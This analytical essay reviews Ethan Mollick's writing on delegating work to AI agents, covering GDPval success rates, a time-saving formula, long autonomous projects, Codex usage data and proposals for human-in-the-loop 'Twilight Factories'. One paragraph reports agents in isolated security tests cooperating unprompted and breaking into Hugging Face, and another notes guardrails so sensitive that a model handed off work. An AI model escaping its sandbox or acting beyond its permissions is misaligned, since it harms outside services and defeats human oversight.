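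The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. Models most often lost because they had not fully followed the instructions, though GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. The models did best on tasks of under two hours and worse as tasks grew longer. Each task came with unusually complete instructions. When the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data in the files, GPT-5 did worse.

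By January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 models were tying or beating the professionals 72% of the time. Mollick used that figure to work out how much time delegation saves.

### The delegation formula

One Useful Thing's *Management as AI superpower* bases the decision to delegate on three quantities. The human baseline time, H, is how long the task would take you. The probability of success, p, is the chance that one attempt by the AI meets your standard. The AI process time, A, is how long you spend asking for the work, waiting for it and evaluating it. Mollick explains the trade-off in words, but it can also be written as a short formula.

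Suppose you let the AI try once and do the task yourself if it fails. You always spend A, and with probability 1 − p you also spend H. Your average time is A + (1 − p)H, compared with H if you had never asked. The difference is:

average saving = H − [A + (1 − p)H] = pH − A

Delegation therefore saves time when p is greater than A/H. If a task takes you an hour and checking the AI's attempt takes half an hour, the AI must succeed more than half the time. If the task takes ten hours and the checking still takes half an hour, a success rate above 5% is enough.

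Mollick takes H as seven hours and p as 0.72, and concludes that you would save three hours on average. Since pH is about five hours, A must be about two. He allows one hour for evaluation, so roughly another hour must be for prompting and waiting. If A were one hour, the average saving would be about four. Two hours is more realistic, because GDPval's graders took 109 minutes on average when they first reviewed a task. With A at two hours, the job takes two hours if the AI succeeds and nine if it fails, compared with seven if you do it yourself.

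In GDPval's older results, experts needed 404 minutes on average to do a task, and reviewing a model's work took about 27% as long. Trying a model first therefore saves time only if it wins more than about 27% of its comparisons. GPT-4o won only 12.5%, and Patwardhan and colleagues calculated that trying it first would slow experts down. The later o4-mini won 29.1%, and trying it first would have saved about 2% of their time.

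### "Forty percent faster and sixty percent cheaper"

In the September essay, Mollick wrote that, by GDPval's estimate, experts would finish "forty percent faster and sixty percent cheaper" if they let the AI try first, corrected it a couple of times if necessary, and did the work themselves if it still fell short.

The figures in the paper are ratios. With GPT-5, experts would work 1.39 times as fast and 1.63 times as cheaply. The speed ratio means they would do about 40% more work per hour, but each task would still take 72% of the original time. The cost ratio means the work would cost 61% of the original amount, a saving of 39%. Mollick appears to have read the 61% that remains, or the 0.63 in the ratio, as the saving.

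Both ratios also match the formula for an expert who can try again without limit, whereas Mollick describes a couple of attempts. The paper's averages and formula give these results:

| Attempts before the expert takes over | Time saved | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|
| One | 11% | 15% |
| Two | 18% | 24% |
| No limit | 28% | 39% |

The row for two attempts assumes that the second is no more likely to succeed than the first. Patwardhan and colleagues think this underestimates the benefit of using the AI, because experts would improve their prompts and get faster at reviewing.

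However, METR's results give a reason to expect the opposite. On tasks near GPT-5's time horizon, METR found that the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, its chance on a first attempt is 50%. After one failure, the task is probably one it can never do, and the chance on an identical second attempt drops to about 17%. Trying again makes sense if you know what went wrong and can explain it to the agent.

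### Does the reviewer catch every failure?

Both calculations assume that the reviewer recognises every bad result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reviewer in Mollick's example misses a quarter of the AI's failures, so that 7% of all tasks go out with a bad result, and that each of these later takes 50 hours to fix. That adds 3.5 hours to the average task. Not redoing the missed tasks at the time saves an average of half an hour per task, so the net addition is three hours, which cancels the three-hour benefit.

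GDPval can't show how often this would happen, and the paper notes that it leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Experts did judge how serious GPT-5's failures were. About 29% of their ratings were bad or catastrophic, including roughly 3% for work that would be harmful or dangerously wrong in real use. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", so much of the AI's losing work would have been usable.

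A win doesn't guarantee usable work either, because the professional's version may also have been poor. Graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time. METR found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than they do on automatic tests.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six current models on the work of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead Epoch's index of capabilities. This is strong evidence against treating a benchmark score as the p in Mollick's formula, although Epoch's tasks may be unusual because it researches AI.

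Results from the Remote Labor Index are more encouraging. The benchmark tests agents on real paid freelance projects and measures how often evaluators judge the result at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3% at high effort, against about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. That is still well below GPT-5.2's 72% on GDPval's tidier tasks. By the formula, though, an agent with a 41% success rate saves time if the client can request and check its work in less than 41% of the time the project would take by hand.

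Long projects also tend to have the lowest p. In the simple model, where errors are independent and any one of them ruins the task, an agent with a one-in-two chance of completing a seven-hour task has a one-in-four chance on a 14-hour task and a one-in-sixteen chance on a 28-hour one. Before subtracting A, the average saving is 3.5 hours on each of the two shorter tasks and 1.75 hours on the longest. Breaking a long project into parts that you can check separately may therefore save more time than delegating it whole.

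### A startup in four days

Mollick argues that management skills can raise p and lower A, citing an experimental class at the University of Pennsylvania in which he challenged students to create a startup in four days. Most were executive MBA students who worked as doctors, managers or company leaders, and few had ever programmed. They built prototypes with the coding agents Claude Code and Google Antigravity, and used chatbots for market research, pitching and financial models.

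Mollick estimated that the students got an order of magnitude further than students before AI had in a whole semester. Most prototypes had a working core feature, but only a couple were fully operational products. Changing direction had also become easy, so students could explore several ideas before settling on one.

He attributes their success to years of practice in defining a piece of work and recognising when a financial model or medical report is wrong. He writes that good instructions to an agent resemble the documents that film directors, architects and Marines already use to delegate. They explain what the work is for, where the agent's authority ends, what a finished result looks like, and what to check before handing it over.

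The class is good evidence that people who can't program can now build prototypes quickly. It is weaker evidence for the value of management skills, because Mollick had no comparison group of inexperienced students using the same tools. He had also recently got a complete old-fashioned adventure game, with art and puzzles, from a single prompt to Claude Code, though he points out that he didn't need anything specific. Management skills should matter most when the user needs a specific result.

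One reader suggested having the AI interview you to write the instructions and then review its own work. The interview could well help, but asking the agent to review its changes barely reduced security flaws in Deng and colleagues' tests. Another reader objected that managers often don't know what they want until they have explained it and seen a result. If so, part of A is useful thinking, and it is wrong to count all of it as overhead.

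### Seventeen PowerPoints and the effect on jobs

Mollick also showed how delegation can go wrong even when the agent succeeds. He gave Claude a corporate memo and asked for a PowerPoint presentation, then another from a different perspective, and kept going until he had 17. "That is too many PowerPoints", he wrote. He warned that people who use agents without asking why they are doing the work will drown in AI content.

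By the formula, each presentation saved him time, because H is the time it would have taken to make by hand, even though nobody would have made the seventeenth that way. For work that you would otherwise leave undone, V, the most time you would be willing to spend to have the result, should replace H, which makes the gain pV − A. For an unwanted presentation, V is zero, and A doesn't include the time its audience wastes. V may be substantial for a check of a published paper that nobody had time to do, which is why the same technology can be so useful in Mollick's reproduction test but so wasteful here.

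Software shows a similar gap between activity and useful output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. Some of the extra code may not be useful. The gap also likely exists because writing code is only part of releasing software. If coding takes 30% of the work, making it instantaneous would raise output by at most 43%, because the other 70% would take as long as before.

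This fits Mollick's view that AI takes over tasks rather than whole jobs. A professor teaches, does research, supports students and fills out annual reports, so an agent that does one of these tasks changes the job without replacing it. METR similarly warns that an eight-hour time horizon would not let AI automate all jobs, since most involve other people, background knowledge and results that automatic tests can't score.

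But employers can cut jobs without fully automating any of them. If agents take over 30% of ten employees' work, seven employees could do the rest, and the other three could lose their jobs unless the employer finds more for them to do. Mollick expects job losses to become a major concern in the coming years, especially at "unimaginative organizations" that use agents to cut costs instead of expanding or changing what they do.

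## Agents that work for hours: from steering to commissioning

Delegation depends on someone who can judge the result, and by June 2026 Mollick was getting results too large for him to check properly. One Useful Thing's *What it feels like to work with Mythos*, published on 9 June, describes his tests of Claude Fable 5, the first model in Anthropic's powerful "Mythos" class to reach the public. Fable worked for up to a dozen hours from specifications several pages long. He thought it was a real leap over every model he had used.

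### A map of travel times

An isochrone map shows how far you can travel in a given time. The first, from 1881, showed journeys from London. Mollick had asked many earlier models for such a map, but none had produced one that was even halfway useful, because making one takes research into thousands of possible trips and many small judgement calls.

He asked Fable for a "fully researched and beautiful" map that let him pick a city and took account of flights, trains, driving, walking and the time needed to get to and from airports. Fable suggested copying the style of the 1881 original, and Mollick agreed. Fable then worked alone for several hours. It started helper agents, which Mollick believes were mostly the cheaper Claude Sonnet, and they gathered more than 2,200 specific flights, rail timetables from the French TGV to the Japanese Shinkansen, and road speeds for each country from academic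 papers. Meanwhile, Fable wrote code, then started more agents to test it.

The map worked, but Mollick noticed that its times for remote places such as Greenland were only estimates. He told Fable to find the actual times. This time it set up groups of agents that did the research and tested each other's results. They found out how often ships sail to Pitcairn Island in the Pacific.

Other people found mistakes that Mollick doesn't mention. In a discussion of his essay on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, one user pointed out that the map had people driving through parts of northwestern Canada that have no roads. Another found many flights in their region that don't exist, including some that never did, and thought the map allowed too little time for immigration. But a third thought the map went beyond the human attempts they could find.

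Spot checks easily miss errors like these. Suppose 2% of the 2,200 flights (44) are wrong. Someone who checks 50 flights at random has more than a one-in-three chance of finding no errors, since 0.98⁵⁰ is about 0.36. They would need to check about 145 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The forum users did better because they looked at places they knew.

### Concord, and an hour of checking

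Mollick's second project was a tool for his own research. He often has to sort messy human answers into categories, for instance by how innovative an idea is. Usually several people rate the same answers, and the researchers compare the ratings statistically to see whether they are reliable. AIs might be able to do much of the rating, but calibrating them against human judgement has been difficult and expensive.

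Fable first wrote a 19-page design document and spent the next nine and a half hours implementing it. The resulting software, which it named Concord, takes in several datasets, calibrates human and AI ratings, and analyses the results. Mollick spotted some errors and omissions, a few of which came from the design he had asked for, and had Fable correct them. He spent only an hour with the results. He was sure Concord wasn't perfect, but expected a software engineer to fix the bugs he couldn't find quickly.

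One Hacker News user called this a dangerous and unrealistic assumption. Another complained that the essay has almost nothing about the quality of the code, such as whether it is tested, documented and secure, or whether Fable could add a feature without taking another nine and a half hours. The user would have asked a human agency the same questions. Others replied that AI is good at low-stakes projects, and that people who order software for themselves may only care whether it does what they expect.

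That defence works for the map but is much weaker for Concord, because a researcher can't easily tell whether a statistical tool is doing what it should. Suppose human raters call 90% of ideas ordinary. An AI that calls every idea ordinary will agree with them 90% of the time without identifying any innovative ones. Concord would still run even if it handled such a case badly. Mollick could see within an hour that Concord could do the job he had described, but showing that its numbers are right would take a different test, such as running it on data that researchers had already analysed by other means.

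Mollick also reports that Fable cost twice as much as Claude Opus and used tokens (the small units of text by which AI companies charge) so quickly that he says running it in production would cost "a lot". He doesn't give a total for either project. He also reports that its security guardrails were so sensitive that it often handed work to the weaker Opus 4.8. One Hacker News user had both problems in a single code review. It used 16% of their weekly allowance in 40 minutes, and Fable handed off to Opus the parts where they needed Fable.

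### From wizard to patron

Mollick's *On Working with Wizards* (September 2025) compared using AI to working with a wizard, where you chant the spell and something happens. With Fable he felt closer to a patron, who describes what he wants, pays for it and judges the result. "I no longer steer; I commission", he wrote. Even that comparison seemed too modest to him, because a patron commissions a single artist and Fable was more like a whole studio he never entered.

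It bothered Mollick that Fable made the hundreds of choices the map required without explaining them or giving him a chance to object. The transcript showed the helper agents at work but not the details of Fable's decisions, and following the whole process would have taken too long to be worth it. Better interfaces might eventually let people see more and intervene midway, but Mollick thinks it more likely that people will have less to do as models improve, and that the black box is "the price of the power".

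Mark Carrigan, who writes about AI in higher education, quotes these passages in *The declining potential for agency with LLMs*. He finds it fascinating to watch Mollick become "gradually depilled" as each generation of models leaves less room for human agency. Carrigan thinks the key shift is that people no longer have to put so much of what they want into words, and that they can no longer exercise the sustained agency over these models that they had over the Claude and ChatGPT of 2025.

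Carrigan is right about the process, but Mollick gained power over the outcome, since he could not have got this map from any earlier model. He had also chosen to ask for it in a few vague sentences. Concord's design document offered more control, because a user can read its 19 pages and change them before building starts. *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* (Mollick, 2026) describes another method, which Mollick used in October. He had Claude Opus 5.5 make many versions of a set of charts, then picked some and gave vague reactions to others. A patron can keep a good deal of control over design this way, but it wouldn't reveal a non-existent flight if every version drew on the same bad data.

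### Is co-intelligence ending?

Mollick had announced the broader change five days before the Fable essay, in *Co-Existence and the End of Co-Intelligence* on One Useful Thing. He wrote that his 2024 book belonged to a world of chatbots, but that AI companies had always wanted autonomous agents, and that the first real coding agents arrived in late 2025. As evidence of their effect, he cited Anthropic's report that AI wrote 80% of its code and that each developer was shipping eight times as much. A reader objected that programmers don't consider lines of code a good measure of productivity, and Demirer and colleagues' results support this objection.

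His own work on the new book was more mixed than the essay's title suggests. He wrote every chapter draft himself, because he thought readers wanted his views and because AI writes dull long-form prose. He used AIs as critics and fact-checkers, which is still co-intelligence. But he delegated most of the book's website to Claude Code, and he let OpenAI's agent, Codex, test a page written for AI readers on dozens of models and write its final draft.

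At the end of June, Mollick (2026) put the claim more carefully in *The twilight of the chatbots*. He wrote that co-intelligence was still common and useful, but was less and less how people used AI for valuable work. He cited an Epoch test in which Claude Opus 4.7 worked alone for 14 hours and built a software package that would have taken a human engineer between 2 and 17 weeks. The tokens cost $251. Assuming a 40-hour week, that is between about $0.37 and $3.14 per hour of human work replaced, excluding the cost of checking the result.

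He also cites a study of Claude Code users in which software engineers succeeded at coding tasks about as often as people in other professions, and experience in the task's subject mattered more. Mollick concludes that experts will use agents to get work done, whereas non-experts once used chatbots to fill gaps in their knowledge. This fits his experience with Concord, whose errors he could spot because he knew the research.

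### What OpenAI's own staff do

Mollick's main evidence that work is moving to agents comes from Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*. The team came from OpenAI and three universities, and two of the academics worked on the study as paid contractors for OpenAI. They analysed usage records for Codex and ChatGPT, and had automated classifiers sort the requests so that no researcher read them. They compared people with personal accounts, people with accounts through an organisation, and OpenAI's own workers. These are their figures for the weeks before 11 June 2026:

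| | Personal accounts | Organisations | OpenAI workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users who used Codex | under 1% | 17.3% | almost all |
| Codex's share of the text generated (output tokens) | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once in a week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |

Mollick writes that a quarter of OpenAI's workers run at least four agents at once every week. In the paper, 28.6% ran five or more at once at some point in the week studied. But outside OpenAI, about two-thirds of Codex users never ran even two at once, so managing a team of agents was still unusual.

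The token shares also make the shift look larger than it is. If someone asks ChatGPT 20 questions and gets 500 tokens in reply to each, then gives Codex one job that generates 100,000, Codex accounts for 91% of the tokens but only one of the 21 requests. At organisations where the researchers knew employees' job titles, Codex produced 88.3% of engineers' total tokens but only 26.8% of the average engineer's, because a minority used it very heavily.

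Johnston and colleagues say that OpenAI is not representative, because its staff know the models well, can use them without limit, and often work on the systems. The Next Web criticised the paper for not addressing whether OpenAI encourages its employees to use Codex, but the paper does mention a company-wide effort with training sessions. During that effort, departments such as legal and recruiting went from generating about 20% of their tokens on Codex to 75% within a month. This suggests that people outside engineering can switch quickly when their employer pushes them and the tool is free for them to use. Other firms may not follow soon. OpenAI's *How enterprises put AI to work* reports that the top tenth of firms by AI use generated 8.3 times as many tokens per user as typical firms, up from 2.6 times in January.

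The study also found people asking for bigger jobs. In a small sample of personal accounts, the share of Codex users who made at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. A classifier estimated how long each request would take, and requests counted whether or not the agent succeeded.

OpenAI later estimated that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. More than half of the tasks in both length groups still needed human help, so much of what looks like commissioning is probably still co-intelligence,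 with the person stepping in less often.

### Dark factories and twilight factories

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in isolated security tests began cooperating without instructions and broke into Hugging Face, a public site for sharing AI models and data. Mollick responded on 31 August with *Agency and Agents* on One Useful Thing. He took the incident as proof that the security risks are real, but he also asked what it implied for ordinary work, and what people in an organisation should do if agents can organise themselves and pursue a goal for a long time. He noted that nobody had set up the agents to ask a person for anything, and suspected that this was becoming the default elsewhere because full automation is the easy option.

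His example of full automation is the Software Factory at StrongDM, a software company, where the rules forbid humans to write or review code. According to a summary of Mollick's March essay *The shape of the thing*, people write plans for the product and coding agents turn them into software. Testing agents then try the software in a simulated customer environment, which they build as needed, and the two groups of agents go back and forth until the results satisfy them. People review the finished product before it ships. Pacheco (2026), in *Software Factory*, attributes to StrongDM's chief technology officer a figure of $1,000 in tokens per engineer per day, which would come to $250,000 over 250 working days.

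Mollick calls this an early example of a "dark factory", where machines do so much of the work that you can turn off the lights. He thinks it can make sense for software, which has relatively clear tests. But the tests are only as good as the agents' understanding of the customer, and if the testing agents share the coding agents' mistake, the software will pass.

For most organisations he prefers what he and his wife and research partner, Lilach Mollick, call the Twilight Factory. Agents still do most of the work, but alongside the agent that coordinates them there is a facilitator agent, whose job is to work out when to involve people. The Mollicks give four reasons for doing so:

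- **Approval.** Agents should not spend money, contact outsiders or open sensitive material on their own authority.
- **Expertise.** AI still lags far behind human experts on parts of many tasks.
- **Variety.** In a study Mollick worked on, AIs produced more commercially viable ideas than groups of people did, but the ideas were very similar. Better prompting brought their diversity close to the human level, though people still had kinds of ideas that the AIs did not.
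- **Interest.** If agents make all the interesting decisions and leave people the approvals and failures, "we will have automated the wrong half of the job". People would also stop developing the judgement they need to supervise agents.

The essay does not report a trial of a Twilight Factory. Approval is the easiest part to build, because a harness can block an agent from sending or buying anything until someone agrees. For the other three, the facilitator itself has to judge when a question is worth asking.

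### Can agents organise themselves?

A month later, in *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) revised part of his view of management, admitting that he "got something fairly large wrong". He had expected that people would need to design how groups of agents work together, much as they would build a company. He now thinks agents can learn to do this themselves, and calls his mistake an instance of the Bitter Lesson, the repeated discovery in AI that more computing power and better learning beat elaborate human rules.

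OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, changed Mollick's mind. About 10,000 agents exchanged 2.7 million messages over 88 hours. OpenAI set the goals, divided the agents into a few groups, changed their direction once and had Codex pass the best ideas between groups, but left the rest to the agents. No manager could have followed the exchange, since one person spending five seconds on each message would need 3,750 hours.

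A computer can check a mathematical proof, so it doesn't matter much that nobody watched the work, but it can't check a company strategy in the same way. Tom Davenport, who co-wrote a book on agents, argues in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (2026) that people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents, and he wants to outlaw large swarms. His limit makes sense if supervision means following what each agent does. It matters less if people check only the result, but then they need a reliable way to check it.

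Mollick's small test suggests that human direction still has some effect. Codex started three agents when he asked it to brainstorm ideas for a post, and thirteen when he sketched three teams in a few sentences. He doesn't say whether the thirteen had better ideas. His correction therefore means that the manager of agents no longer has to draw up the organisation chart, but still has to choose the goal and judge the result.

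### Would an agent know when to ask?

The same essay describes how one of Mollick's personal agents, which could read his email, noticed that he had put the wrong project number in a message about a town permit. The agent drafted a correction and contacted him. This is encouraging for the Twilight Factory because a facilitator should do roughly the same, although this agent had only one person to ask.

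Asking about everything would defeat the purpose. If Fable had consulted Mollick on 300 choices for the map, at two minutes each, he would have spent ten hours answering. A question is worth asking when

e × L > I

where e is the chance that the person's answer would correct a mistake, L is the time the mistake would cost, and I is the time the interruption costs. With a 5% chance of preventing a ten-hour mistake, the expected saving is 30 minutes, and a ten-minute question is worthwhile. With a 1% chance the saving is six minutes, and it isn't.

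But the agent has to estimate e, and an agent that is confidently wrong will put it near zero and stay silent when it needs help. In 2024, Claude would probably have done this over the price of paperclips. A second agent acting as facilitator might notice some of these cases, but it could easily miss the same errors as the first.

Choosing the right person is also hard. *The Organizational AI Gap* (Mollick, November 2026) describes a study in which Google researchers placed an AI teammate on more than 20 real teams for five months. The AI did a lot of useful work, but it bothered senior people with minor problems. When someone casually asked how a poster was coming along, it shared an unfinished draft that the owner had not wanted anyone to see. Mollick himself observes that agents tend to go back to whoever started a task instead of the right person. A facilitator built on the same models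 would start with that weakness.

Even a facilitator with perfect judgement would need an employer willing to pay for it. A reader of *Agency and Agents* objected that managers have no reason to preserve the enjoyable parts of work if doing so makes automation less efficient, and that journalists and teachers already accept low pay because they care about their jobs. This objection is serious for the fourth reason but much less so for the other three, since approval, expertise and variety can save a firm from expensive mistakes or improve what it sells. Mollick answers that interesting decisions train the experts a firm will need later. But employees can take that training elsewhere, so each firm has an incentive to automate the decisions now and hire people other firms have trained.
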